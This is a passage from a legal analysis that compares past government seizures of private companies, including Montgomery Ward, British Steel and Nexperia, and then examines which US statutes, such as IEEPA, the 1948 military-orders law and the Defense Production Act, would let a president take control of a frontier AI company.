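Montgomery Ward, a Chicago mail-order and department store company, was the hardest test of the act. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to follow the War Labor Board's orders to extend a union contract, and its Chicago workers went on strike. In April 1944, Roosevelt ordered the Commerce Department to take over the Chicago operation. Avery would not leave his office, so two soldiers carried him out. The government withdrew on May 9, the day the workers voted to keep their union.

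Avery still refused to obey the board. On December 27 Roosevelt ordered the Army to seize Ward stores and warehouses in seven cities, and this time the Army stayed for almost ten months. Company leaders resisted throughout, and the Army had to replace managers who refused its orders. The law required the government to pay a fair rent for seized property, but Roosevelt's order did not set an amount. Disputes over what the government owed for wartime seizures of other businesses reached the Supreme Court after the war.

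The government asked a federal court in Chicago to declare the second seizure lawful. In January 1945 Judge Philip Sullivan refused. He held that the 1943 act covered businesses that produced things, that Ward only sold goods, and that the president had no separate constitutional power to seize the company. But he let the Army stay while the government appealed. In June an appeals court reversed him by two votes to one, interpreting "production" to include the distribution of goods. The Army returned the stores in October, and in November the Supreme Court set the rulings aside because the case was moot.

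The Army stayed after Ward won in the trial court. The government later returned the stores, which ended the company's chance of a final ruling, so the courts never settled whether the seizure was legal, even though it had lasted most of a year. The case is therefore weak legal authority for either side, but it is good evidence of what a president can do before the courts reach a final decision.

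### British Steel, 2025–2026

The British government recently seized control of British Steel and later nationalized it. The company, owned by the Chinese group Jingye, ran the country's last two working blast furnaces, at Scunthorpe in northern England. In March 2025 Jingye said it was losing £700,000 a day, turned down a £500 million government offer and began consulting workers about closing the furnaces. Officials advised ministers on March 28 that there was "no affordable solution", according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government’s intervention in British Steel’s Scunthorpe site* (2026). The business department told the auditors that it then had no budget or legal power to intervene. On March 31 it learned that orders of raw materials were being canceled or diverted. A blast furnace that runs out of materials and cools is very expensive to restart.

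Ministers recalled Parliament on a Saturday, April 12, and it passed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* the same day. It was the first time since the bank rescues of 2008 that Parliament had answered an industrial crisis by extending the government's powers in this way, according to American Legal Blogger's *UK passes emergency legislation to authorize public interest directions* (2025). The act works in stages:

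1. If a steelmaker's assets in England are at risk of falling out of use, and the business secretary thinks it in the public interest to keep them running, the secretary can give the company and its directors binding directions. These can cover contracts, payments, hiring and the appointment of officers.
2. If the company disobeys, or there is a risk that it might, the secretary can do anything with the assets that the company could do, and can enter the site by force. Anyone on the premises must give reasonable help.
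3. Disobeying a direction, or refusing to help, without a reasonable excuse is a crime with a maximum of two years in prison.
4. The government can recover its expenses in taking control from the company. Ministers may set up a compensation scheme for the company, but nothing requires them to.

Jingye kept all its shares in British Steel but lost access to the premises and the accounts. Within two days the company had an interim chief executive and a new chief commercial officer. By the end of January 2026 the government had issued 17 instructions and spent £377 million, including £15 million on advisers. The furnaces stayed alight, but production was behind target almost every week. The National Audit Office counted the money that went to British Steel as a loan and found no sign that the company could repay it.

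The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* criticizes the minister's directions as "disguised legislation", because they bind people as a law does but Parliament has no chance to examine them. The objection would be stronger for AI, where a direction about how a model behaves could affect millions of users.

The 2025 act did not let ministers take ownership of the company. They introduced a second bill in May 2026, when the cost of raw materials, salaries and other working capital had reached about £484 million, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). The *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* became law on July 15, and the government took British Steel into public ownership overnight. The next day, the minister Blair McDougall apologized to the House of Commons because the transfer regulations had taken effect before members received them.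 He said the government had needed to act outside working hours. He also promised an independent valuer in the autumn to decide what Jingye should receive, and warned that the amount "could be nil", according to Westminster Brief's *British Steel* (2026).

Jingye says it has invested more than £1.2 billion in British Steel, according to ABC News' *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026) that Jingye called the proposed compensation "virtually zero" and opened consultations under an investment treaty. On July 21 Jingye Steel (2026) also threatened to sue officials and British Steel's managers. The 2025 act protects people from lawsuits over anything they did to comply with a direction, so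 such claims might fail in an English court. Jingye was still demanding full compensation in late August.

In September the Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026) reported that British Steel was still costing the public £1.3 million a day. The committee welcomed the rescue but said the government had no credible plan to make the company financially sustainable.

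### Nexperia, 2025–2026

The Dutch government used a much older law, the Goods Availability Act of 1952, to intervene at Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers buy in huge numbers. The economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the act on September 30, 2025. It lets ministers issue orders to keep essential goods available in an emergency, and no minister had used it before, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) attributes the decision to serious governance shortcomings. The government feared that Nexperia's technology and production capacity would leave Europe.

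For one year, Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff, and Karremans could block or reverse company decisions. He did not take possession of the factories or install a manager, and normal production could continue. Wingtech kept its title and received no payment.

The Enterprise Chamber, a part of the Amsterdam appeals court that handles disputes inside companies, took stronger measures than the minister. It found "well founded reasons to doubt" how Nexperia was being run, according to Dutch News' *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025). It suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had founded Wingtech, and placed nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management. Press reports of a Dutch government takeover often treat the minister's order and the court's measures as one action,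 although they had different legal bases and lasted for very different lengths of time.

China, where Nexperia does much of its packaging, responded by restricting exports of the company's chips, and carmakers in several countries ran short. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, after seven weeks. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presents the suspension as a constructive step in response to Chinese measures to restore supplies. The Associated Press reported in *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* (2025) that it was unclear who would regain control of operations.

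A year later, Wingtech had not regained control of Nexperia. In September 2026, Wingtech announced that a Chinese court had frozen about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company, along with Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries (Global Times, *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*, 2026). In November, the Enterprise Chamber barred Wingtech from interfering in Nexperia's daily business and ordered it to withdraw certain claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). By then, the court-appointed officials were looking for investors who might buy a majority or minority stake (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). The officials denied planning to split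 up the company, but Wingtech said they had proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest.

### Could Britain do this to Google DeepMind?

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain's example matters to at least one frontier AI developer. The existing steel laws do not apply to the company, because the 2025 act covers only businesses that manufacture steel and the 2026 act covers only steel companies.

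Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 in one day. British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, though they can declare that it violates human rights, including the right to property. If Parliament gave ministers the same powers over AI developers, a minister could give directions to DeepMind's managers and, if they resisted, take control of its British assets. Researchers on the premises who refused to help could be prosecuted.

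Such a law might still give ministers less than they wanted. The steel act applies to assets used in England, and directions given under it must serve their "continued and safe use". Google could hold copies of the weights, and the computers to run them, in other countries. A minister who controlled the London offices would then have the premises and some of the staff, but not necessarily the models. Because DeepMind's parent company is American, the US government could also retaliate, as China did over Nexperia.

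### What carries over to AI

The six cases compare as follows. British Steel and Nexperia are stated as of late 2026.

| What was taken | Legal authority | Who ran it | How long | Owners' payment | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main US railroads | 1916 statute, in a declared war | Director general, later with federal managers | 26 months | Rent based on past income | Congress returned the lines |
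| US telegraph and telephone systems | 1918 joint resolution, in a declared war | Postmaster general, mostly through existing managers | 12 months | Negotiated, or 75 percent of the offer and a right to sue | Congress repealed the power |
| North American Aviation plant | President's general powers | Army officer, with existing managers | 3 weeks | Company kept its government contracts | Strike over, Army left |
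| Montgomery Ward stores and warehouses | 1943 statute, disputed in court | Commerce Department, then the Army | 2 weeks, then almost 10 months | Fair rent promised, no sum in the order | Returned before a final ruling |
| British Steel's Scunthorpe works | 2025 statute | Interim executives under ministers' directions | 15 months | Left to a valuer, possibly nothing | Nationalization under a 2026 statute |
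| Control over changes at Nexperia | 1952 statute | Existing company, with a ministerial veto | 7 weeks | None | Order suspended, court measures continued |

A president could fairly cite the American cases to show that the government has an established practice of temporarily seizing large private businesses and that owners can get them back. The cases are poor support for acting without Congress. Congress had authorized the takeovers of the railroads and the telephone and telegraph lines in advance, and the government's main argument in the Montgomery Ward case also rested on a statute. The remaining case, North American Aviation, is weak support because the owners hardly objected. Three of the four takeovers also took place during a declared war. Competition with China over AI, however serious, does not trigger a statute that applies only in wartime.

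If the president did find a suitable statute, the older cases would help the government much more, because judges in 1919 refused to consider whether Wilson had really needed the telephones or the cables. The AI company's best argument might then be about the meaning of a few words in the statute, as Montgomery Ward's was. Legislators who wrote about plants, mines and articles were not thinking of model weights, and three judges in Chicago disagreed about whether "production" covered a department store.

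Most of these governments also wanted the business to continue as before. The Army wanted North American to keep building the same aircraft, British ministers wanted the furnaces to stay lit, and the Dutch minister's order prohibited changes. The railroads are a partial exception. McAdoo rerouted traffic and pooled equipment, though the basic service stayed the same. None of the cases is a precedent for part (c) of the test order, under which staff would have to remake a product against the owners' wishes.

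Takeovers were easier when managers and workers cooperated. Railroad workers received higher pay, and British Steel's employees kept jobs that Jingye had been about to cut. Ward's workers also stood to gain, but its managers resisted and the Army struggled. An AI company's researchers might side with their employer, and they would be harder to replace than a store manager. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard links the prospects of nationalization to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people have never written down. Officials who seized all of a company's documents might still not know why its last training run failed.

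Unlike a steelworks, a model's weights can be copied, which could help either the company or the government. Jingye could not move its blast furnaces abroad, but an AI company that expected a seizure could copy its weights to several countries the same day. Dutch officials have already found it hard to control a company when some of what it needs is abroad. A government that only wants a working model, however, needs far less than Wilson or Roosevelt did. Copying the weights would be quicker and cheaper than a seizure, but it would also weaken the president's case for keeping the offices and staff.

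Copying also weakens the assurance that a takeover is temporary, which made the American takeovers easier to accept. The government gave up the railroads when it returned them to their owners in 1920, but it could return an AI company and keep a copy of its model. Even if it kept no copy, the return might come too late to be worth much. Montgomery Ward's stores were still useful after ten months under Army control, but an AI model can fall behind its competitors in that time.

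## National emergencies and wartime laws on taking over plants

President Wilson took over the railroads under a law that Congress had passed sixteen months earlier. A president who wanted the test order to survive in court would look for a similar law. Several are still in force. Some apply only in wartime, others require a declared national emergency, and one from 1948 requires neither. Congress wrote all of them before frontier AI companies existed, so whether they apply depends largely on whether words like "plant" and "articles" cover a company that makes software.

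### What a declaration does

A national emergency declaration lets the president use powers that Congress has already written into particular statutes. The National Emergencies Act of 1976, which begins in the U.S. Code with *Termination of existing declared emergencies*, sets the procedure. These powers take effect only when the president "specifically declares" a national emergency. The president must send the declaration to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal.

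The president must also name the statutes he intends to use. Under the U.S. Code, officials may not exercise any emergency power "unless and until the President specifies the provisions of law" that authorize it. Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush declared an emergency and listed nine sections of the laws on the armed forces and the Coast Guard. A later order can add more statutes, but it cannot create a power that no statute grants. Adding a sentence to the test order that declares AI a national emergency would therefore give officials no new right to enter the company's offices.

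In early December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that "in my view AI is a national emergency". Headlines reported that he had declared one, but Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, pointed out that only the president can formally do so, that no vote followed the speech and that it changed no law. Sanders was asking Congress to legislate, and said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Even a president who said the same words in a speech would not have activated any emergency powers unless a published declaration followed.

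### Why Congress can rarely end an emergency

The president can end an emergency at any time by proclamation. It also lapses on its anniversary unless the president gives notice in the preceding 90 days that it will continue. Presidents routinely give that notice, and by September 2023 they had renewed Bush's 2001 emergency 22 times.

Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto it. A president who declared the emergency will usually do so, and overriding him takes two-thirds of the votes in each house. If every senator votes, 34 can sustain the veto. Chief Justice Roberts noted this obstacle in the 2026 tariff case, writing that only "a veto-proof majority in Congress" could restrain such a power.

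The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot change people's legal rights without presenting the measure to the president. Congress switched to joint resolutions two years later.

In recent cases, Congress's power to end an emergency has depended on the president's cooperation. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, but he vetoed both resolutions, and the emergency lasted until President Biden ended it on his first day in office. In 2023 Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency with a law that Biden signed. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterms, so from January they could pass a resolution to end an AI emergency, but they would be far short of the two-thirds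 needed to override a veto.

Congress can at least force a fairly quick vote on ending an emergency. A committee has 15 calendar days to report a resolution, and the full house must vote within three more. The other house then has the same deadlines, so the process takes about five weeks unless either house votes to take longer. Each house must also meet every six months to consider whether an emergency should end. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* notes that the law does not explain how to calculate the deadlines. A successful resolution stops the use of emergency powers from a given date, but it does not affect "any action taken" that was still unfinished on that date. Officials who had already copied an AI company's weights would argue that this exception protected the copy.

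### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, is the usual legal basis for American economic sanctions. A president who cited it for the test order would have to show three things:

- A foreign threat: the country faces an "unusual and extraordinary threat" with its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States".
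- A declared emergency: the president has declared a national emergency about that threat.
- A foreign interest: the property is something "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest".

The test order does not easily meet the first condition, a foreign threat, because the military's dispute is with an American company over an American product. A president could instead declare an emergency over Chinese attempts to steal the weights, and judges might well accept that this threat was foreign. In the tariff case, the government argued that courts cannot review a declaration. But the U.S. Code's *Unusual and extraordinary threat* allows a president to use the act's powers only against the declared threat. Securing the weights would at least relate to the threat of theft, while taking over the company because it refused to remove restrictions from a model would not.

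Foreign investors might satisfy the third condition. Normally a shareholder owns shares and not the company's property, so a foreign fund with 5 percent of an AI company has no claim on its servers. But the phrase "any interest" is broad. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Chicago refused to stop the government from freezing an American charity's assets, reasoning that the foreigners the charity was meant to help had an interest in its funds. The president could cite that case. The company would answer that a charity holds its money for its beneficiaries, while a small investor is one of many people who hope to profit from a business.

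Even when a foreign interest is involved, it is unclear whether IEEPA allows a seizure. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* lets the president "direct and compel" the use or transfer of property, as well as block or prohibit such dealings. In *Dames & Moore*, the Supreme Court upheld an order that made American banks transfer Iranian assets. A president could argue that the same words cover temporary possession of a company. However, Congress dealt with confiscation separately in 2001, allowing it only when the country "is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked", and only from foreigners who took part in or helped with the hostilities. Bush used this power against Iraqi government funds in March 2003. It would not apply to an American AI company, even during a war. The confiscation clause does not settle whether a president could take temporary possession, because the company's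 owners would keep title under the test order. But if Congress allowed confiscation only from foreign enemies, it is hard to believe that the older wording already let presidents take over American businesses.

IEEPA also has an exception for "information or informational materials". The president may not use the act to regulate or prohibit their import or export, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The statute's examples include films, photographs and CD-ROMs. Two federal judges relied on this exception in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. An AI company could argue that weights are information too, though people run weights rather than read or watch them. The exception would help mainly against a ban on sending weights abroad. It does not cover property that stays in the United States, where officials would carry out part (a) of the test order.

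IEEPA could still help a president in smaller ways. He could block a hostile government's shares in the company or demand the company's records about foreign customers. The act also shields people from liability for what they do in good faith in reliance on an order issued under it. A cloud company ordered under IEEPA to hand over a customer's files might therefore comply even if its lawyers doubted the order, because it could be penalized for refusing and would risk little by obeying.

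### The tariff decision and the major questions doctrine

In 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country, and the government relied on the president's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that these words do not authorize tariffs. Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but put their rulings on hold, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court's decision, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

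All six justices in the majority agreed on an ordinary reading of the text. IEEPA's long list of powers does not include the power to impose tariffs. Many statutes let officials "regulate" something, but the government could not find one in which that word included the power to tax. When Congress grants tariff powers, it does so clearly and with limits.

That reasoning weakens the case for seizing a company under IEEPA. In other statutes, Congress has explicitly let presidents "take immediate possession" of a plant or "requisition and take over" a factory, but IEEPA has no such words. Roberts also described its verbs, in a part of the opinion that all six joined, as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An AI company with customers abroad engages in foreign commerce, so the president could cite that description. But it fits an order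 about those foreign sales much better than an order to occupy the company's headquarters.

Roberts had a second argument, the major questions doctrine, with its demand for clear words from Congress. The Court had used the doctrine in 2023 against the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt, and in 2022 against a vaccine mandate for 84 million Americans. In both cases the government had found statutory words that could be stretched to cover what it wanted. Roberts gave several reasons to be suspicious of the tariffs:

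- Presidents had used IEEPA for almost fifty years without finding a tariff power in it.
- The claimed power had no limit on amount, duration or scope.
- The sums involved were enormous.
- The Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress.

Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined this part, so it did not command a majority. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes a Court split into three camps. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough. Justices Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented. They had applied the doctrine in earlier cases but would not apply it to foreign affairs in the same way. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Roberts Court Rejects Trump's Tariffs* (2026) counts four separate opinions that embrace the doctrine in different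 ways.

The doctrine may have more than three votes in a case about AI. The dissenters objected to its use in foreign affairs, and seizing an American company at home might not count as foreign affairs. Kagan's group does not need the doctrine to reach the same result. Gorsuch complained that they had asked the doctrine's questions under another name, since they too noted that no earlier president had claimed the power and that the power was extraordinarily broad.

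The president's lawyers would reply that the test order concerns one company, while the tariffs affected the whole economy. That distinction is reasonable, but a court would also ask how far the claimed power extends. If a few foreign shareholders are enough to let a president take over an AI company under IEEPA, a president could take over nearly any large publicly traded company on the same grounds.

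### Radio and wire facilities

Unlike IEEPA, section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 explicitly allows the president to take control of private facilities. The current text, in title 47 of the U.S. Code, treats radio and wire facilities differently.

To take over radio stations, the president only has to proclaim a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or some "other national emergency". He may then close the stations, or authorize a federal department to use or control them, in return for just compensation. In an old opinion, the Justice Department concluded that he could take over all the country's radio stations, or merely stop them from sending particular messages abroad. The power is very broad, but AI companies do not broadcast. The section also covers devices "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations", which computers do, but the president may close or take over such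 a device only if it is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added that wording in 1951 because an enemy might use radio signals to navigate.

The president may close or take control of "any facility or station for wire communication" only after proclaiming that "a state or threat of war involving the United States" exists. Congress added this power in January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor. A congressional report explained that the authority Wilson had used over wire and radio systems was no longer in force. Legislators evidently did not think the existing radio power covered telephone lines, which makes it harder to argue that either power covers computing.

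During a threat of war, the president might have a fair claim to a data center's network equipment, but hardly to the AI chips, the company's offices or the model weights. The FCC's *Communications Act 1934* (1934) defines wire communication as sending writing, signals, pictures and sounds by wire or cable, together with all facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". This could be read to cover the whole data center, because customers send questions to a model over cables and the data center sends answers back. The better reading is that the building exists to do computation and that sending the results is incidental, since otherwise every office with an internet connection would be a wire facility.

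Control of wire facilities must end within six months after the war or threat of war ends. The section also does not authorize the president to take any action "the force and effect of which shall ..." past that date. The government would have trouble complying if it kept a copy of the weights. An owner who thinks the government's offer is too low receives 75 percent of it and can sue for more, as telephone companies could in 1918.

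### The 1948 law on military orders

The most promising statute for the president is section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, better known as the law on the military draft. It requires neither a war nor a declared emergency. The current text is the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, section 3816 of title 50, and it works in steps:

1. The president decides that national security requires prompt delivery of "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized the government to buy "exclusively for the use of the armed forces". (The law also covers atomic energy programs.)
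2. If the order will cost more than $25 million, the president notifies the armed services committees of both houses and waits 60 days while Congress is in session.
3. The government places the order with someone who operates a "plant, mine, or other facility" capable of producing the goods. It must tell the recipient that the order comes under this law.
4. The recipient must fill the order on time and give it the priority the president sets. Willful refusal is a felony with a maximum of three years in prison.
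5. If the recipient does not deliver the quantity, kind or quality ordered, the president may "take immediate possession" of its plant, mine or other facility and run it, paying a fair rent.

The law was one of the two statutes whose conditions Truman had not met when he seized the steel mills. The other, a requisition power in the Defense Production Act, has since lapsed.

As it stands, the test order would fail under section 18 because the company refused a demand made during contract negotiations and had received no order under this law. The president could correct that by placing a proper order for an unrestricted model. If the company then delivered a model with restrictions, it would arguably have failed to produce the "kind or quality" ordered, which is one of the grounds for taking possession.

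The company would first argue that weights are not "articles or materials". In 2015 a federal appeals court held, in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission*, that "articles" in a trade statute meant material things and did not include digital data sent over the internet. The 1948 law lists mines and materials and has a special provision for steel, but it leaves out services, which the Defense Production Act covers. The president could try to avoid this problem by ordering servers with the model already installed. A server is an article, but the dispute would be about the software on it, and most AI companies do not make servers.

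The second argument would be about the word "plant". People don't normally call an office full of researchers a plant, so the president would do better to rely on "other facility". Courts often read a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it. After "plant" and "mine", "facility" probably means a place that produces physical goods. The president could answer that, under the law, a facility counts as capable of producing goods if it is already "producing or furnishing" them, and the company was already furnishing the military with a model. A court that accepted weights as articles would find it hard to deny that the place where staff create them is a production facility, so the two questions will probably have the same answer.

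The Montgomery Ward litigation gives little help with either, because the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's broad reading of "production".

### Whose plant is a rented data center?

Section 18 lets the president take a facility "of such person", meaning the person who received the order and did not fill it. The AI company received the order, but the cloud company owns the data centers. Whether they count as the AI company's facilities depends on what it rents. If it rents an entire building and operates the machines itself, the building is arguably its facility, as a rented factory would be. If it buys computing time in a building that also serves hospitals and banks, the facility is the cloud company's, and the AI company's refusal would not allow officials to take it.

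The government could instead send an order directly to the cloud company. But computing time is a service, so it is even harder to describe as an article or material than weights are. The cloud company might also comply, and then the president would have no grounds for taking its building.

The weights raise a similar problem because Section 18 allows the president to take possession of a facility, and the weights are files. The president could claim them as part of the facility's contents, like the machine tools in a factory. That would support using the weights on the premises while the government held the facility, but it would not obviously support making a copy to keep, since the law describes the owner's payment as rent. If the weights are stored in a cloud company's building, this argument would work only if that building counted as the AI company's facility.

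### Laws that need a war

Two other statutes allow the government to take over plants in wartime. One is *Industrial mobilization*, section 4882 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. Older articles call it section 2538 because a January 2021 law renumbered it. It applies "in time of war or when war is imminent". As with section 18, the government must first place an order and be refused. The president may then take possession of a plant that is equipped to make weapons, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or could readily be converted to do so.

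The word "supplies" supports the president's case better than "articles", because title 10 defines it to include "material, equipment, and stores of all kinds". "Manufacture" is less helpful, because companies train models and few people would call that manufacturing. The company could also argue that war was not imminent, but that argument might fail. The statute does not require Congress to have declared war, and it does not specify who decides whether war is imminent. Judges in 1919 would not examine whether Wilson had needed the telephone system, and judges today might be just as reluctant to reject a president's claim that war with China was imminent.

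An older law, from March 1917, is still in title 50 of the U.S. Code. It lets the president requisition "any factory" in time of war, even if the owner has no government contract and has not refused an order. It defines a factory to include a "building used for manufacture, assembling, construction, or any process". A data center is a building used for processing data, so this definition fits it better than anything in the newer statutes. It also would not matter if a cloud company owned the data center, since the president could requisition it from that company directly. An owner dissatisfied with the payment receives half of it and can sue for the rest.

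The company and its cloud provider would reply that Congress was writing about ships and war material for the Navy, and that "any process" at the end of such a list means an industrial process. They would also have a good argument about timing, because the 1917 law has no clause for an imminent war. In 1970 the highest military court read "in time of war" in another statute to mean a war declared by Congress, and Congress has not declared one since 1942. A civilian court would not have to follow that decision, and might rule that a large undeclared war is enough.

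### The test order under each statute

The table applies each statute to part (a) of the test order, assuming the president has met the condition in the second column.

| Statute | Condition | Offices | Model weights | Rented data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a foreign threat, and a foreign interest in the property | Probably not | Probably not, though the president might block some foreign dealings | Probably not |
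| Section 706, radio | Proclaimed emergency | No | No | No, except for any radio station on the site |
| Section 706, wire | Proclaimed war or threat of war | No | No | Perhaps the network equipment |
| Section 18 (50 U.S.C. § 3816) | Military order not filled | Possible, if an office is a "facility" | Doubtful | Only if the AI company operates them |
| Title 10, § 4882 | War or imminent war, and an order refused | Doubtful, because of "manufacture" | Doubtful | Doubtful |
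| 1917 law (50 U.S.C. § 82) | Time of war | Doubtful | Doubtful | Possible, as a building used for "any process" |

No single statute gives the president everything in part (a), and outside wartime only section 18 could plausibly give him any of it. He could avoid section 18's 60-day wait by keeping the order below $25 million. He would have to approve the takeover himself, because a 1991 executive order lets cabinet secretaries place orders under section 18 but not take possession. If he did wait, the law would let either house of Congress block the order by simple resolution, but that veto is almost certainly invalid after *Chadha*.

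The major questions doctrine would be less of an obstacle here than under IEEPA, because the phrase "take immediate possession" is very clear and Congress attached conditions, rent and a criminal penalty to the power. The company would have to argue that the law's scope is unclear, and that Congress would not have included one of the country's most valuable industries under the words "other facility". Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito might prefer to give the president more room on a question of military supply. The other six might ask only what the words meant in 1948, which favors the company.

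Even if a court let officials hold only the offices and not the data centers, the president could still get most of what he wanted. Staff normally work on the weights from their desks, through accounts on the cloud company's servers. Officials in the offices might find a computer still logged in, and they could use it to download the model without entering a data center.

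## What the Defense Production Act lets a president compel

Using the Defense Production Act of 1950 would avoid two problems with the takeover statutes. The act covers services as well as goods, so less depends on whether model weights are "articles", and its main powers require neither a war nor a declared emergency. But those powers let a president direct what a company supplies and to whom, not take possession of the company. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026, the legal argument was mostly about how far a president can change the product a company must supply.

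### The parts of the act

Congress passed the act less than three months after the Korean War began. It had seven parts, called titles. When Congress first renewed the act in 1953, it kept only three of them, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group.

| Title | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I | Priority orders, compelled acceptance of contracts, allocation | In force |
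| II | Requisition of property | Expired in 1953 |
| III | Loans, purchases and other money for production | In force |
| IV | Price and wage ceilings | Expired in 1953 |
| V | Settlement of labor disputes | Expired in 1953 |
| VI | Controls on consumer and real estate loans | Expired in 1953 |
| VII | General provisions, including information gathering | In force |

Title I contains the powers to compel production:

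- Priority order: a company must perform a defense contract before its other contracts.
- Compelled acceptance: a company that the president finds capable of performing such a contract must accept it, even if it would rather not do business with the government.
- Allocation: the president directs how companies distribute their goods, services and facilities, and can attach whatever conditions he thinks the national defense requires.

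The Defense Department routinely places priority orders, about 300,000 a year, and they already cover software and IT services, according to law professor Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). Each order carries a rating, which a supplier must pass on to any company it needs something from to fill the order. An AI company with a rated order would have to place a rated order with its cloud company, which would then have to put that work ahead of its unrated customers' work. The government could therefore get priority in a rented data center without giving the cloud company a direct command.

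Rozenshtein relies on James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the country's highest military court, who found that officials have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. During that war, they rationed aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian producers. Baker describes the statute's broad wording as the sort that government lawyers slip into a bill "when no one is watching". The wording gives a president broad power, but courts have said very little about its limits.

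Title III lets the government pay for production through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and promises to buy, but a company can turn the money down. Title VII lets the government demand records, reports and testimony, and President Biden relied on that power for his 2023 reporting rule for AI developers.

The act defines "national defense" broadly to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Biden used the act to ease shortages of fire hoses in 2021 and baby formula in 2022, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. The second Trump administration has used it to increase domestic production of minerals and energy, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* reports. An AI company would therefore have little chance of showing that its model is unrelated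 to national defense, especially if the military was already using it.

### Why compelling a contract differs from seizing a company

A company that must accept a defense contract still runs itself. Its managers decide who does the work and how, it collects the contract price, and it can sell its remaining capacity to anyone else. In a seizure, a government official takes over all of those decisions, including ones unrelated to the military.

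The expired Title II shows that Congress distinguished the power to allocate from the power to take property. It let the president requisition equipment, supplies and facilities, but only if the need was immediate and he had exhausted other ways of getting them on fair terms. Truman's lawyers called this procedure cumbersome in the steel case. If the allocation power in Title I already let a president take property, Congress would have had no reason to write a separate title with stricter conditions, or to let that title lapse.

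A president could argue that Title I covers "facilities", which the act defines to include buildings. That is a fair argument for directing part of a data center's capacity to the military, but a poor one for occupying the building. Title I contains no words like "take immediate possession", which Congress had used only two years earlier in the 1948 law on military orders. So the Defense Production Act does not support the occupation of the offices and data centers in part (a) of the test order, or the federal manager in part (b).

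Another problem with part (b) is that the Act allows priority orders only for contracts "other than contracts of employment". A president can use one to require the AI company to do a job for the military, but not to make a particular engineer work for the company.

The act's penalties also leave the company in private hands. The maximum for willfully disobeying a Title I order is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. A general sentencing law can raise the fine for a company to $200,000. That is still trivial for a frontier AI company, so executives would worry more about prison. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and a company that ignored the court would risk much larger fines for contempt. But the act does not let the government take over the plant if a company refuses an order. To do that, the government would have to place the order under the 1948 law as well and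 meet that law's conditions.

The act protects companies that comply from damages claims by customers whose orders arrive late as a result, even if a court later finds the government's order invalid. A federal appeals court held in 1976 that this protection could cover delays caused by informal government requests as well as formal orders. The case concerned airliners that McDonnell Douglas delivered late to Eastern Air Lines during the Vietnam War. An AI company that delayed service to its customers after a call from the Pentagon could cite that decision, which makes it easier for the company to give in without a formal order.

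### When a company may reject an order

The Commerce Department's regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 700.13, starts from the rule that a company must accept every rated order. It may not charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated orders. It normally has 10 or 15 working days, depending on the rating, to accept or reject the order in writing. As long as it does not discriminate among customers, it may reject an order for reasons that include these:

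- The buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
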